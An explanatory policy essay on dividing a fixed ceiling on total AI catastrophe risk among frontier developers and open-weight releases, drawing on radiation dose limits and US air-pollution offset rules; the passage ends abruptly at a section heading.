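# New AI developers, open-weight releases and a fixed limit on total AI risk

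## What a fixed AI risk budget is and how each new developer uses part of it

A fixed AI risk budget is a ceiling on the total probability that AI developers, taken together, cause a defined catastrophe over a stated period. Each additional developer working at the most advanced level uses part of the budget, and each model released for anyone to download may use some too. Once the budget is used up, another developer can begin such work only if existing developers reduce their risk or the ceiling is raised.

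No government or AI developer appears to have adopted such a budget. The idea combines the existing numerical risk limits that regulators set for aircraft, reactors and rocket launches with the existing safety policies in which AI companies describe what they would consider too dangerous to release. The arguments about dividing a budget come from writing on AI, from fields such as pollution control, where governments have had to divide a fixed total, and from worked examples with invented numbers.

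### Risk, thresholds and shares

In safety engineering, risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. A risk threshold is a limit on acceptable estimated risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects examples from older industries. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear industry treats a member of the public's risk of death as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year, and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

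Both of those limits apply per unit of activity. An airline that doubles its flights can double its expected accidents and still comply, and adding a second reactor does not reduce the risk allowed for the first. A risk budget is a less common kind of risk threshold that covers everyone's activity at once. A share is the part of the budget that one developer or one release may use.

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest capability level of the time. An incumbent is a frontier developer already operating when a regulator sets or divides the budget, and an entrant is one that starts frontier work after the division.

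A limit on AI risk means little unless it specifies which harms it covers. "AI catastrophe" could include an engineered pandemic, a cyberattack on a power grid, or an AI system that escapes human control, and a 1% ceiling on all of these together is much stricter than a 1% ceiling on each. Koessler and colleagues illustrate this with rocket launches. The US aerospace industry used to have a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three launch hazards: explosive debris, toxic release and blast overpressure. To simplify licensing, it switched to a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for the three combined. The total allowed risk barely changed, because the three old limits added up to 90 in a million and the new one is 100 in a million. The example doesn't show how to divide a limit among competing developers, since all three hazards came from the same launch and no rival companies were competing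 for a share of the allowance.

A budget also needs a period. A limit of 1% a year, used in full every year, compounds to about 9.6% over ten years, far more than a limit of 1% for the whole decade. Koessler and colleagues suggest that twelve months might suit the yearly business cycle, but they note that developing a biological weapon can take several years, so a one-year window could miss the harm. They see less choice about which places the limit covers. AI companies serve users all over the world, so it may have to cover harm anywhere.

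A shared risk budget must specify which developers' risks count towards the total. Koessler and colleagues can leave this out because they are writing about decisions that individual companies make. One possible criterion is training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into making a model. The EU's AI Act already presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose systemic risk. Compute is a poor measure of danger, and Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter for models that deserve scrutiny, but a first filter is roughly what is needed to decide which developers the budget covers. Some cases would still be hard to decide, because frontier AI blurs the line between those who produce a system and those who use it, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. For example, one company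 can take another's model and train it further for its own purposes. Whoever sets the budget would have to decide in advance whether that second company needs its own share.

### The arithmetic of a shared ceiling

Let pᵢ be the probability that developer i's models cause the named catastrophe within the period. Suppose, for now, that the developers' risks are independent, so that a failure at one company makes a failure at another neither more nor less likely. The probability that developer i causes no catastrophe is 1 − pᵢ. Multiplying those terms together for all n developers gives the probability that nobody causes one, and the total risk R is whatever remains. R must not exceed the budget B:

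R = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ) ≤ B

The symbol ∏ stands for the multiplication across developers. If every developer receives the same share s, then (1 − s)ⁿ = 1 − B, and therefore

s = 1 − (1 − B)^(1/n)

For small probabilities this is very close to B/n. Adding up the developers' risks slightly overstates the total because it double-counts the cases in which two of them cause a catastrophe in the same period, but those cases are very rare when the probabilities are small.

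With an illustrative budget of 1%, five developers who each pose a risk of 0.2% would together pose 0.996%, just within the limit. A sixth developer at 0.2% would raise the total to about 1.19%. To stay within 1% on equal terms, each of the six could pose about 0.167%, so the original five would have to cut their risk by roughly a sixth. If the five stayed at 0.2%, the newcomer could pose only about 0.004%, a fiftieth of its current risk.

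| Developers | Total risk if each poses 0.2% | Equal share under a 1% budget |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.996% | 0.201% |
| 6 | 1.19% | 0.167% |
| 8 | 1.59% | 0.126% |
| 10 | 1.98% | 0.100% |

The ceiling limits only the total risk, so developers' shares don't have to be equal. One developer at 0.6% and four at 0.1% each also come to just under 1%.

The 1% figure keeps the arithmetic simple and is not a recommendation. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable likelihood of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged, across industries and jurisdictions, from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year. A ceiling of 1% a year would be 10,000 times the highest of those likelihoods, for a harm that could be far worse. Treating the developers' risks as independent is also a simplification, because a common-cause failure, in which one flaw defeats several developers' safeguards at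 once, would change the totals.

The pᵢ are probably the weakest part of the calculation. There is little data from past incidents, so estimates rest mostly on modelling and expert judgment. Koessler and colleagues add that the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which understand what their models can do, and governments, which have the intelligence on who might misuse them. A binding limit also gives a company a reason to produce a low estimate. For these reasons, they recommend that risk thresholds should for now inform decisions about training and release but not determine them. To enforce the fixed budget in the example above, someone would have to be able to tell a developer at 0.2% from one at 0.167%, and current methods are far from that precise.

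Koessler and colleagues prefer a less direct route, which a regulator could adapt to shares. The regulator or company first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then builds a risk model, which maps the pathways from what an AI model can do to actual harm, and uses it to work out the level of ability at which the risk would pass the limit without added safeguards. The company then tests for that ability, which is much easier to measure than the risk. If a sixth developer arrived under a shared budget, the other five would face a stricter test. They would have to add safeguards at a lower level of ability or use stronger ones.

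### What current limits cover

Companies and legislators have so far set limits for single models and single firms. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to define thresholds beyond which risks would be intolerable. Their pledge, quoted in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), concerns "severe risks posed by a model or system". It contains no figure for the total risk the sixteen companies might pose together.

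Many of the companies later published safety frameworks, documents that set out how they test for severe risks and what they will do about them. In December 2025, METR, a research organisation that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, counted twelve companies with such frameworks. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. A month earlier, the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the number at "at least 12" and said it had more than doubled within the year. Some developers had made the Seoul promise but not yet acted on it. METR's undated list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six of them, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

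Nine of the twelve frameworks rely on capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards before the company may go ahead. Anthropic's policy at the time, for example, placed one at the point where a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. (Companies revise these documents often. Anthropic's had gone from version 2.2 to version 3.4 by the time of a later list, METR's *Published company policies*, so the tally describes December 2025.)

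Capability thresholds cannot serve as shares of a risk budget, because nobody can add them up. Risk depends on a model's ability to help with a weapon, but it also depends on how many people want such a weapon, whether they can get access to the model, and how well society has prepared. Two companies can therefore be below the same capability threshold and pose quite different probabilities of catastrophe. Developers also define their risk tiers differently and test at different intervals, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

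The new laws follow the same pattern. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on safety frameworks, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's Senate Bill 53 requires each large frontier developer to publish how it assesses whether one of its models could pose a catastrophic risk. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks each signatory to define risk tiers in terms of model capabilities and lets it add risk estimates. In the passages METR quotes from the two texts, each developer's duty concerns its own models.

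Even individual AI companies have mostly not added up their own risks. Risk managers in other industries may take a weighted sum of separate risks, or accept a new risk only after an equal or greater reduction elsewhere. When Ziosi and colleagues reviewed AI developers' frameworks, they found that developers tend to decide on one risk at a time, and that aggregation is "often absent or left implicit". They say aggregation is hard because the risks affect one another, some are much easier to quantify than others, and the harms are so different (deaths from a weapon, money lost to a cyberattack, erosion of trust, discrimination) that they may have no common scale. A budget limited to one named catastrophe would avoid part of this last problem, but each company would still need to combine every route to that catastrophe into one probability. A budget would also cap the risk accumulated across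 all developers, and Ziosi and colleagues list how to measure that as one of the field's unsolved problems.

Compliance would be hard to check as well. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed twelve developers' documents, concludes that vague commitments make it hard to tell whether a company has kept them. A company that adopted every leading practice found among its peers would score 54% on the assessment, triple the median. Several companies have since published fuller versions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, which covers evidence up to 3 June, judged that the updated frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI still "sometimes lack quantitative thresholds".

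### Open-weight models

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. Many leading companies keep the weights of their best models on their own servers and sell access, which lets them filter requests, watch for abuse and cut off users. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Researchers can examine it closely, and small firms can adapt it to their needs and keep their data private. Malicious users can also train it to stop refusing harmful requests, and the developer can neither see them do it nor recall the copies. Eleven of the twelve frameworks that METR compared include measures to keep unauthorised people from obtaining the weights, but these measures cannot protect weights that a developer has published.

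An open release can therefore use up part of a risk budget even when no new company has appeared. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one of the five developers in the example publishes its weights, which raises its risk from 0.2% to 0.4%. The total becomes about 1.19%, the same as if a sixth developer had arrived. The extra risk may be smaller, or close to nothing if equally capable models are already available for download, and estimating it requires evidence about the particular model.

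### Five answers to a full budget

When the budget is full and another developer or release arrives, regulators have five broad options:

- They can cut the existing developers' shares to make room for the newcomer.
- They can leave existing shares in place, typically through grandfathering (giving existing firms their shares free, usually according to past activity), and require the entrant to obtain an offset, a reduction in someone else's risk, before it adds its own.
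- They can sell the shares, or let developers trade them, so that the price decides who uses the budget.
- They can set aside absolute risk, which is the risk a developer's models pose whatever others are doing, and judge each release only by its marginal risk, the amount it adds to what existing models and tools already pose.
- They can reject a fixed budget altogether, on the ground that it shields incumbents from competition and encourages regulatory capture, the bending of regulation to serve the firms it regulates.

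## The case for cutting existing developers' shares when another arrives

The argument for cutting existing developers' shares is based on how much risk the people exposed to it have accepted. Someone who accepts a 1% chance of catastrophe from AI has accepted it for AI as a whole. A sixth developer's arrival doesn't make that person willing to accept more, so the limit stays at 1% and all six developers have to share it. In the running example, the original five would go from 0.2% each to about 0.167%.

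The five might object that they were there first, but it is hard to see how an early start, which can bring a company customers and experience, could also give it a right to endanger other people. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues against excusing one's own risk by pointing to other people's. Its example is a biology laboratory whose poor security gives it a 1% chance each month of causing a pandemic. If the staff learn that another laboratory is just as careless, their own conduct is no more acceptable than before. The post doesn't discuss seniority, but if the other laboratory had opened a year later, few people would say that opening first entitled the older one to impose its 1% risk.

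The fairness argument supports keeping the ceiling at 1% more strongly than it supports cutting the incumbents' shares. If nobody has a right to endanger others, the entrant has no such right either, and a regulator could keep the ceiling at 1% by turning the entrant away. To justify cutting the incumbents' shares, the argument must also assume that once society has decided to tolerate some risk for the sake of AI's benefits, everyone able to provide those benefits has an equal claim to the risk allowance. An incumbent could dispute that because it has already built something with its share, while the entrant may have only plans.

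### Three ways to divide the ceiling

Equal division is the simplest rule, but a regulator could give larger shares to developers that provide more social benefit, or ask for the largest cuts from those that can reduce risk most easily. The table applies each rule to five existing developers, A to E, and a new one, F. It assumes that A provides three times as much benefit as each of the others, and that A and B can easily halve their risk while the rest cannot. All three divisions keep total risk at or just under 1%.

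| Rule | A | B | C, D and E (each) | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.167% | 0.167% | 0.167% | 0.167% |
| By social benefit | 0.375% | 0.125% | 0.125% | 0.125% |
| By ability to reduce risk | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Equal shares require no judgement about whose work matters more. They also put pressure on the riskiest firms first, because a developer that poses only a 0.1% risk would not have to change anything until an eleventh developer arrived. But they treat a company serving hundreds of millions of people the same as one with a handful of customers.

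Dividing risk by benefit has a partial precedent within single companies. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) describes a developer's risk tolerance as a "budget" to divide among different capabilities, partly according to their expected benefits. A company focusing on coding, for example, might accept more risk from AI-enabled cyberattacks. Within a company, the same managers weigh the risks and the benefits, but rivals applying for shares each have a reason to exaggerate their benefits. An entrant's benefits are also only a forecast, so this rule would probably favour large incumbents.

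The total falls at the lowest cost when the developers that can cut most easily make the largest cuts. In the table, A and B make room for F, and the other developers don't have to do anything. But this approach penalizes a developer that invents a cheap safeguard by shrinking its share, while a developer that claims to have no options left keeps its 0.2%. A regulator could soften this by making the other developers pay for A's and B's reductions, which leads towards offsets and trading.

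### How radiation protection leaves room for newcomers

Radiation regulators already use a limit that covers many sources. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an advisory body whose recommendations many countries follow, sets the limit for a member of the public at 1 millisievert (mSv) a year. A millisievert is a unit of radiation dose, adjusted for its likely effect on health. According to ICRPaedia's *Dose limits*, the limit applies to the sum of a person's exposures from activities that regulators have accepted as justified, excluding natural background radiation and medical treatment. Because the limit applies to the total, it stays at 1 mSv for people living near a nuclear power station when a second one opens nearby.

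Because that limit applies to a person, regulators need a separate figure for each plant, called a dose constraint. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) advises setting it between 0.1 mSv and just under 1 mSv a year, so that the doses from all the sources affecting one person add up to less than the limit. The regulator should take account of neighbouring sources and possible future ones. In England, the constraints are 0.3 mSv a year for any new source and 0.5 mSv for any single site, according to the official guidance *Radiological protection of people and the environment*, updated in May 2024. A new source that used its full 0.3 mSv would leave 0.7 mSv for everything else.

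An early scheme from Argentina shows how a regulator can calculate the room to leave. Beninson (1982), in *Limitation of Future Radiation Exposures from the Present Operation of Nuclear Fuel*, wrote the condition as

∑Hᵢ ≤ f × L

Here Hᵢ is the highest yearly dose that activity i will eventually cause, ∑ sums over all activities, L is the 1 mSv limit, and f is a fraction below 1 that reserves part of the limit for unforeseen sources. Argentina reserved half the limit for everything outside the nuclear fuel cycle (power stations and the plants that make and process their fuel). To divide the other 0.5 mSv, officials assumed that nuclear capacity would eventually reach 5 kilowatts per person. They then capped the radiation dose per unit of electricity at a level where installations elsewhere would add 0.2 mSv, leaving 0.3 mSv for the local plant. This in effect gave shares to reactors that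 did not yet exist. The rule also led to a requirement that the country's third nuclear power station capture radioactive carbon.

When Beninson presented the scheme, an audience member asked why the fuel cycle should get half the limit and not 10 or 20%, and suggested that such divisions might impose "essentially arbitrary constraints". Beninson accepted that the choice was a matter of judgement. The argument for a large reserve was that doses from long-running plants can peak far in the future, when an important new activity may need a share of the limit.

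This precedent supports a common ceiling better than it supports cutting incumbents' shares, because new facilities face the stricter standard. The Health Protection Agency's *Application of the 2007 Recommendations of the ICRP to the UK* advised the British government to choose a constraint below 0.15 mSv for new nuclear power stations and waste facilities, and to leave existing ones under their current arrangements, because designers can reduce exposure more easily in a new plant than operators can in an old one. Assessors have since used the 0.15 mSv figure for new reactors, as in the *Independent dose assessment of General Nuclear System's UK HPR1000*.

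British regulators have also had plenty of room below the dose limit. The *Sizewell C Independent Dose Assessment Report* estimates that the most exposed people near this new power station would receive 0.0047 mSv a year from it alone. Adding its two older neighbours and past discharges brings the figure to 0.028 mSv, less than 3% of the limit. Regulators can add a source that small without cutting the shares of existing ones. The IAEA also lets regulators disregard other local sources when they set the constraint for a very remote uranium mine. But an engineered pandemic could reach everyone, so the risks from all frontier developers have to be counted together, wherever the developers are.

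The comparison is weakest on accidents. The 1 mSv limit covers the doses people receive from plants in normal operation, and the English guidance excludes nuclear accidents from it. For accidents, regulators use a risk constraint, which accounts for both the probability and the harm of an event and applies to one source at a time. The IAEA warns that estimates of that probability can be very uncertain. An AI catastrophe resembles an accident much more than a routine discharge, so the best-developed part of the radiation system deals with an easier problem than AI regulators would face.

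The United States may soon show whether a fixed limit on public radiation doses can hold while the number of sources grows. A presidential order of May 2025 calls for nuclear capacity to rise from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050. In July 2026 the US nuclear regulator, the NRC (2026), proposed dropping the rule that operators must keep doses as low as reasonably achievable. It would keep the existing public dose limits despite the planned expansion, but would allow case-by-case exceptions, and enough of these could weaken the limits.

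### What happens when a share shrinks

Suppose a developer launches a model with a risk of 0.2% and learns three months later that its share has been cut to 0.167%. It can add filters, restrict the most dangerous abilities to vetted users, or withdraw the model, which would hurt customers who have built products on it. If the developer has published the weights, it cannot recall them.

A developer's share of the risk limit can shrink by any amount, but safeguards tend to come in steps. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* gives a fictional example in which a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, needs "cyber security level 3" to keep the yearly risk of a given amount of economic damage below 1%. If a new entrant's arrival cut that limit to 0.83%, the developer would have to check whether level 3 was still enough. If not, it might have to move up a whole level, at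 a cost out of proportion to the small reduction in risk it needed.

Developers have not yet produced the numbers that a regulator would cut. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that none of the twelve companies it assessed expressed its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. Almost all scored below 10% on defining a tolerance.

A developer may also have already paid for data centres and a long training run on the assumption that it could use 0.2%, and investors will pay less for a share that a new entrant can shrink. Radiation regulators take such costs seriously. The Environment Agency's *Developing guidance for setting limits on radioactive discharges to the environment* includes an assessment of how proposed limits would affect the operator's finances. Another response is to plan for tighter limits in advance. In its advice on new plants,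 the HPA recommended a strict design standard partly because scientists might revise their view of the health risks during construction. An AI developer could similarly design for half its current share, but it would pay for that margin whether or not any entrants came.

Automatic cuts would also give companies a way to hurt each other. If developer A sets up a nominally independent sixth developer, each of the six gets 0.167%. A then controls 0.333%, up from 0.2%, and each of its four rivals loses a sixth of its share. A could register the new company the month before a competitor's launch. Radiation regulators have faced a similar problem, because an operator can split one source into several to avoid regulation. UK law defines a single new source as a facility or group of facilities that can be "optimised as an integral whole". An AI regulator would similarly need to count companies under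 common control as one developer, and to decide whether a large investment or a supply of computing power amounted to control.

Most of these problems come from cuts that arrive suddenly, and a regulator has three main ways to make them less sudden:

- It can reserve headroom. If it divided the 1% by eight from the start, each of the five developers would get 0.125%, and three more could enter before anyone's share changed. Until they did, more than a third of the budget would go unused, and the five would have made their cuts for companies that might never exist.
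- It can change shares only at scheduled reviews. Reviewing old permits is ordinary practice for radioactive discharges, and the IAEA's *Regulatory Control of Radioactive Discharges to the Environment* (2018) covers it. But with yearly reviews, an entrant that was ready just after one of them would have to wait almost a year.
- It can give notice. If a sixth developer started at 0.2% and the other five had six months to adjust before all six moved to 0.167%, the total risk for that year would be about 1.1%. To stay within 1%, the entrant would have to wait out the notice period.

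These measures work better together. The regulator could keep one share vacant, so that five developers each had 0.167% and a sixth could start at once. At the next review, after a period of notice, the regulator would cut all six shares to about 0.143%, which would open another vacancy. Nobody would face a sudden cut, and the total would not exceed 1%. The drawbacks are that one share would usually go unused and that a second entrant in the same year would still have to wait.

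### Whether safety work can keep up

Headroom and notice affect the timing of the cuts but not their eventual size. Each developer can pose about 0.2% risk if there are five developers, and about 0.1% if there are ten. The LessWrong post puts the number of frontier developers at between three and ten, depending on how one counts, so ten is plausible.

Suppose each developer's models would pose a 2% risk without safeguards, and its safeguards prevent 90% of that, leaving 0.2%. To reach 0.1%, the safeguards must prevent 95%. If more capable models meanwhile double the underlying risk to 4%, the safeguards must prevent 97.5%, so the share of risk they fail to prevent has to fall from 10% to 2.5%. Developers will probably have used the easiest measures first, which makes each further reduction harder. Ten developers could all adopt a safety technique that one of them discovered, but such discoveries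 may not keep pace with the arrival of new companies. If safety work fell behind, developers would have to hold back their more capable models, or the regulator would have to stop admitting entrants.

By the time the tenth developer arrives, the original five have had to halve their risk, even if none of them has become less careful. This is the hardest consequence for supporters of shared cuts to defend, because people usually expect a regulator to tighten a company's limits because of something the company did. Their best answer is that the danger to the public can grow even when a company's conduct stays the same. Beninson gave that reason for limiting each nuclear plant in advance, pointing to what had happened with some ordinary pollutants after "many releases, each of which was considered small".

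## The case for keeping existing shares and making entrants find room

To keep a careful company from losing half its share because others have arrived, a regulator can leave existing shares alone and make each entrant find room under the limit. US air pollution law has treated new factories roughly this way since the 1970s. Economists have found mostly poor results, although much of the harm came from a feature that an AI regulator could leave out.

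### Reasons to protect existing shares

Stable shares can make spending on safety worthwhile. Suppose developer A pays for research that cuts its risk from 0.2% to 0.1%. If the regulator divides the budget afresh whenever a company arrives, the next entrant can use the room A has made, and A has in effect paid for a competitor's admission. If A keeps its 0.2% share, it can use the spare 0.1% for a more capable model or charge an entrant for it. Bialek, Gregory and colleagues (2022), in *Still your grandfather's boiler*, note that stricter rules for later entrants reduce uncertainty for investors. They also point to economic research on how grandfathering can help solve the tragedy of the commons, in which people overuse a resource that none of them owns. A shared risk budget is such a resource. But once someone uses A's spare 0.1%, total risk returns to 1%, so the public gets none of the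 reduction.

A regulator can also inspect five companies more closely than fifty. Becker and Henderson (1997), in *Effects of Air Quality Regulation on Decisions of Firms in Polluting Industries*, interviewed officials in Rhode Island and found that inspectors concentrated on large plants and visited smaller ones once or twice a decade, or never. Nationally, about 20% of plants making organic chemicals had at least one inspection between 1985 and 1992, compared with 2.4% of plastics plants, which were smaller and about fifteen times as numerous. AI regulators will have far fewer companies to inspect, but each developer could need a lot of expert attention, and Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, say regulators still have to build the capacity to review developers' safety arguments. This is a good reason to admit entrants no faster than the regulator can hire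 staff, but a weaker reason to stop at five companies.

Another argument is that whoever wants to raise the total should have to justify it. Buhl and colleagues recommend that developers write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to show otherwise. But they recommend this for every frontier developer, and an incumbent that replaces its model with a more capable one may add as much risk as a new company would. The Clean Air Act handles a similar problem by applying the rules for new plants to old plants that make major modifications.

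Stavins (2005), in *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, reports two further arguments from pollution policy. Building controls into a new plant is often cheaper than adding them later, much as the HPA argued for radiation, and changing the rules for existing plants seems unfair. The cost argument applies only partly to AI, because a developer can add filters to a model already in use but has to choose the training data before training starts.

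### Closed lists, spare room and offsets

A regulator could protect existing shares in three ways. With a closed list, nobody could join the original five developers, even if they later cut their combined risk to 0.5%. (A single centralised AI project would be a closed list of one.) If the regulator instead granted licences while room remained, a sixth developer could use the spare 0.5%, but it would have to wait if the five were using the whole budget. With an offset rule, it could enter even then if it first got someone else to reduce their risk.

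The closed list is the simplest option to run but the hardest to defend, because it turns companies away even when there is room for them. The Clean Air Act uses versions of the other two options.

### First come, first served in clean areas

Where the air is cleaner than national standards require, the Act limits how much dirtier it may become. The allowed worsening is an increment. For sulphur dioxide in an ordinary area, the current regulation, eCFR's *Prevention of significant deterioration of air quality*, sets an increment of 91 micrograms per cubic metre over 24 hours. In large national parks it is 5. The system works as follows:

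1. The first company to apply for a permit for a large new source in an area fixes the baseline. Pollution already in the air at that date doesn't count against the increment, so existing plants keep their place for free.
2. The applicant must use the best available control technology. It must also show that its emissions, added to other increases since the baseline date, will not exceed the increment or breach national standards.
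3. If the regulator grants the permit, the plant uses up part of the increment, and the next applicant has to fit into the rest.
4. When nothing is left, the regulator may refuse a permit.

*Preventing Significant Deterioration Under the Clean Air Act* (Stensvaag, 2006) explains that the statute doesn't tell regulators how to divide an increment among competing applicants. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) chose first come, first served in 1978, while warning that this "may not be adequate on a long-term basis". Almost every state has kept that rule. Regulators have often let one applicant take nearly the whole increment, and in 1981 the EPA approved a change to one state's rules that the agency expected to use 87.3 of the 91 micrograms.

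New York tried to save room for later applicants with a policy that no project should take more than 25% of the available annual increment without special clearance. If an AI regulator applied the same rule to an unused 1% budget, the first developer could take 0.25%, the second about 0.19% and the third about 0.14%. Some room would always remain, but the tenth developer could take only about 0.02%.

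Stensvaag also describes an accounting practice that an AI regulator should avoid. Suppose a plant has a permit to emit 600 tons a year but has recently emitted 300. When a second plant applies, the regulator may count only the 300 and give the newcomer room that the first plant has a legal right to use. If both plants then emit all they are allowed to, the area can exceed its increment without either breaking a rule. An AI regulator could make the same mistake by admitting an entrant because an incumbent with a 0.2% share currently poses a risk of only 0.1%. To keep total permitted risk under the ceiling, it would have to count the full 0.2%, even if half of that share went unused for years.

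### Offsets in areas that are already too polluted

Where the air fails a national standard, no increment is left to hand out. A company can still build a large plant, but it has to do more:

1. It must install equipment that achieves the lowest achievable emission rate, whatever the cost. Existing plants need only "reasonably available" controls, which regulators choose with the owner's finances in mind.
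2. It must secure emission reductions from existing sources in the area. Under the EPA's *Emission Offset Interpretative Ruling*, it may own those sources itself or deal with another owner. The reductions must generally be in the same pollutant, and they must improve the area's air overall.
3. The reductions must exceed the new emissions. For volatile organic compounds, which help to form ozone, the general ratio is at least 1.1 to 1, according to LegalFix's *Plan submissions and requirements*. A plant that will emit 100 tons a year has to find cuts of 110.

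Offsets can be expensive. Bialek and colleagues cite 2001 prices for sulphur dioxide offsets of about $6,000 to $7,700 per ton per year.

Applied to AI, the same ratio would require a sixth developer posing a 0.2% risk to secure reductions totalling 0.22%. If the five incumbents shared those cuts equally, each would go from 0.2% to 0.156%, and the total would fall from about 1% to 0.98%. Each incumbent would then pose less risk than the 0.167% it would be allowed under equal shares. But the incumbents would have agreed to the cuts, and the entrant would have paid for them, perhaps by funding better safeguards or by compensating an incumbent for withdrawing an old model.

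The requirement to offset like with like would also matter for AI. If the budget covered only engineered pandemics, reducing the risk of cyberattacks would not make room for anyone.

Finding a seller would be harder in AI than in air pollution. A chemical company may be able to buy offsets from a furniture factory that doesn't compete with it, or create them by closing one of its own old plants. An AI entrant would have to buy from the companies it hoped to compete with, and if they all refused, the offset rule would keep entrants out just as a closed list would. A regulator could prevent this by holding some shares in reserve or by making incumbents sell, but that would bring the system closer to the auctions and trading in other proposals.

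### Fewer new plants opened

*Effects of air quality regulations on polluting industries* (Becker and Henderson, 2000) used data on individual plants from 1963 to 1992 to measure how the rules affected entry. The 1997 version, which describes the method, covers four industries that emit a lot of volatile organic compounds: organic chemicals, metal containers, plastics and wood furniture. Since 1978, the government has classified every county each year by whether it meets the ozone standard, and counties that don't meet it face stricter rules. Becker and Henderson could therefore compare the change in plant openings after a county came under the stricter rules with the trend in counties that met the standard.

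Failing the standard reduced the number of new plants by 26 to 45%, depending on the industry. The effect was largest in organic chemicals, which had the largest plants. Some of the missing plants opened in cleaner counties, so the national loss was smaller than these figures suggest. The study also can't separate the effect of offsets from that of the equipment rules, which applied to the same plants. But it does show that entry rules can keep out a large fraction of newcomers without banning any.

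The rules also shifted new plants in most of the four industries from large companies towards small single-plant firms, which regulators watched less closely. In three of the four, new plants in the strictly regulated counties started out 22 to 68% larger than those elsewhere. Becker and Henderson suggest that companies built everything at once to avoid repeated negotiations, which for a major plant could mean almost weekly meetings for two years.

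AI companies might respond in similar ways. Some could train models just below the size at which they would need a share, where the regulator would know less about them. Others could ask for a large share at the start because they expect a second application to be as slow as the first.

### Old plants stayed open longer

Stavins explains how strict rules for new plants can increase pollution. An owner replaces an old plant when keeping it running costs more than building a new one. Rules that make new plants more expensive delay replacement, and if new plants would have been cleaner anyway, dirtier ones stay in use longer. The effect can be temporary. In one estimate Stavins cites, tighter US standards for new cars in 1981 led people to keep old cars longer and raised carbon monoxide emissions by about 1% over the first four years, but by 1990 emissions were 4.5% lower than they would otherwise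 have been. The increase may persist longer with power stations, because they last much longer than cars.

When Congress exempted existing coal boilers from new federal sulphur dioxide rules in 1977, it expected most of them to close after about 30 years of operation. Bialek and colleagues found that more than 40% of the boilers running in 1977 were still running in 2018. They compared exempt boilers with regulated ones, allowing for differences in the boilers and in state rules. The published version, *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025), estimates that the exemption reduced a boiler's chance of retiring in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60%, and that exempt boilers ran for about 1,150 more hours a year. It puts the resulting damage at up to $2.5 billion a year. The 2022 version estimated up to $65 billion, so the dollar figure is much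 less certain than the direction of the effect.

Other studies are less clear about pollution. Stavins describes a study of power plants from 1969 to 1983, which found that regulation increased their average age by more than 22% but mostly found no significant effect of age on emissions. Becker and Henderson estimated that new organic chemical plants had a 56% chance of surviving their first five years if they opened in the mid-1960s, and a 94% chance if they opened just before regulation began. However, they called their survival estimates disappointing, and most of the factors they tested had no statistically significant effect. *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*, by Bushnell and Wolfram, studied what happened when the government became stricter about old coal plants that underwent major modifications. Owners spent less on plants that might lose their exemption, with no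 discernible effect on emissions.

For coal power, at least, the rules did protect dirtier incumbents. They gave old plants a guaranteed share of the permitted total and, separately, a weaker safety standard. The estimates for boilers mainly measure the effect of the weaker standard. An AI regulator could let incumbents keep their shares but require the same safeguards and quality of evidence from everyone, which would remove much of the reason to keep an old, risky model in use.

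AI models also have much shorter lives than boilers. Stavins expects the distortion to be worst for long-lasting equipment. Developers often replace their leading models within a year, so an exemption for a particular model would soon stop mattering, but one for a company could last as long as the company, however many new models it released.

### From a licence to a limit on numbers

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) was an early proposal for licensing frontier AI. It recommended safety standards, registration and reporting requirements, and enforcement powers for regulators, possibly including the power to require a licence to deploy or even train the most capable models. A company would qualify by meeting the standards, and the proposal set no limit on the number of licences. In the running example, a sixth developer as careful as the other five would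 receive a licence, and total risk would rise to about 1.19%.

Buhl and colleagues have since suggested that regulators could use safety cases to check whether developers comply with future rules. Their illustrative safety case defines unacceptable risk as at least a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. Like the aviation and nuclear limits, that figure doesn't cap total risk. A regulator could turn it into a budget by replacing the fixed figure with the developer's share of the total and refusing new licences once it had allocated all the shares. California's Senate Bill 53 is much further from such a system, since it doesn't require developers to have a licence.

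A licensing system could unintentionally limit the number of developers. From 2002 to 2014, the US permit process for a new coal boiler took 496 days on average, according to figures that Bialek and colleagues cite. After a wait that long, an AI entrant's model would probably be out of date. If incumbents could update their models during the wait, the delay alone might keep newcomers out. A regulator could reduce this advantage by setting the same deadline for deciding on an entrant's first model and an incumbent's next one.

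### When the newcomer is safer

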